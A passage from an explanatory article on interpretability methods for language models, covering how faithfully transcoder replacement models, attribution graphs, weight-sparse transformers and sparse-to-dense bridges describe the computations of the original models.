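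The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still reports about 50% for full replacement.

The individual MLP copies are much better than this suggests. Their average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs had an independent 4% chance of spoiling the answer, half the answers would be spoiled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore measures reconstruction (the error in each layer) separately from replacement (how well the whole model's predictions match the original's). According to its subtitle,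 many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so some of the readability credited to transcoders may already have been present in the MLP.

Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), the replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of an agent-memory task and, unlike the Anthropic test, didn't exclude easy prompts, so the two figures can't show that transcoders have improved. The paper also reports finding no circuit for one stage in that model, and uses the 98.7% to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. Output agreement can't rule that out, because the replacement might produce the same tokens in a different way.

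### What the error terms hide

To study a single prompt, Ameisen's group build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their original values. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it would match even if the features explained nothing. If an MLP outputs 10, for example, the error term supplies 3 when the features supply 7, and all 10 when they supply 0.

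The useful measure is therefore how much of the influence on the answer passes through the error terms. Ameisen's group draw a graph of how the words in the prompt activate features, which activate further features and finally the answer. The graph includes the error terms but not what causes them. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced to the prompt through features alone, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. In each case, the rest passed through at least one error term.

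On unusual prompts, the error terms can hide nearly all of the model's computation. In one example, the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Fixing the attention patterns hides another part of the computation. The model was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it chose (B), 1945. The graph showed that a feature for the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

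Making a graph readable loses more detail. The completeness score measures how much of the important input to each node comes from something other than error terms. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes.

Ameisen's group compared the two models' mechanisms by making corresponding changes inside both. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the size of the effects could become badly wrong. In a separate test, the group switched off one feature and measured the effect on another. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs are useful for forming hypotheses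 but can't replace the experiment.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately, but the match between effects stayed about the same or became slightly worse. Choosing the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore give a worse account of the mechanism. The researchers also point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the MLP's and fail on other inputs.

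The cross-layer design can also misrepresent how the original model works. For a prompt about the capital of Denmark, separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another, while the cross-layer version compressed the chain into features at the first layer. The compressed version is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the original really builds up the signal step by step.

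A 2026 paper offers a simple test for such problems. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) scores a replacement in three ways:

- replace one MLP at a time and leave the rest of the model unchanged;
- replace all of them, but give each the input it would have had in the original model;
- replace all of them and let errors pass from layer to layer.

A copy that computed exactly what each MLP computes would score about the same on all three. A replacement that does well only when errors pass between layers may have learned to make later parts correct earlier ones, which the original doesn't need to do. The paper also presents VPD, a method that divides the network's weights into simpler components instead of imitating its activations. At equal sparsity, VPD matched the original's predictions more closely than transcoders trained layer by layer, as is usual. Part of that lead may come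 from the training goal, since VPD is trained directly on the model's final predictions. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders that way.

Anyone who wants to run these checks can use the library described in Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*, or train new cross-layer transcoders with *CLT-Forge* (2026).

### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

Another approach is to train a language model that is easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. These models have no teacher, so they are not students, and studying their circuits shows only how these models themselves work.

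To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues remove as many nodes as they can while keeping performance at a target level, fixing each removed node at its average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the string.

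Gao's group used one of these circuits to predict a failure that nobody had noticed. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens and comparing the average with a threshold. Two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.04 over 50. The group therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than agreement on short lists, where many other mechanisms would also give the right bracket.

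The pruning method used to find circuits can also produce misleading ones. Drori tested it on a nonsense task, in which a man's name should be followed by "is" and a woman's by "when". It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In the circuit, but not in the full model, one node tracked the gender of the first name. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. These results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights.

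Pruning can mislead because parts of a model may cancel each other out. If one node adds 5 to an answer and another subtracts 5, removing only the second creates an effect the full model never had. A comment on Drori's post proposes removing many different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary, instead of removing all of them every time. A circuit that really produces the model's answers should keep producing them after most of these removals.

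To explain an existing dense model, Gao's group train a sparse model beside it and connect the two with bridges. Before each attention step and each MLP, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge to the other for making the same predictions as the dense model. The sparse student is therefore trained to match its dense teacher at every stage as well as in its final output.

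The bridges let researchers change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change into the dense one. In the first test, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write one, though the effect was weaker.

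These tests show that the dense model contains information that its later layers use roughly as the sparse channel suggests, but not that it computes that information by the same steps as the sparse model. A bridge could also create part of the match itself, by combining scattered activations in the dense model into one clean signal. Chormai's group guard against this in SubDistill by limiting the corresponding map to rotations and reflections, so that the student has to learn the structure itself.

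*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights in a sparse model can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This means the sparse model is easier to read, but it doesn't measure how well the sparse model describes a dense one.

Computation and researchers' time limit how far the approach can scale. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and each of the three circuits that Gao's group interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the extra computation in training. Gao's group suggest bridging a sparse model to a large one only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such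 as deception or refusing requests. Both of their published tests of bridges used four-layer models.
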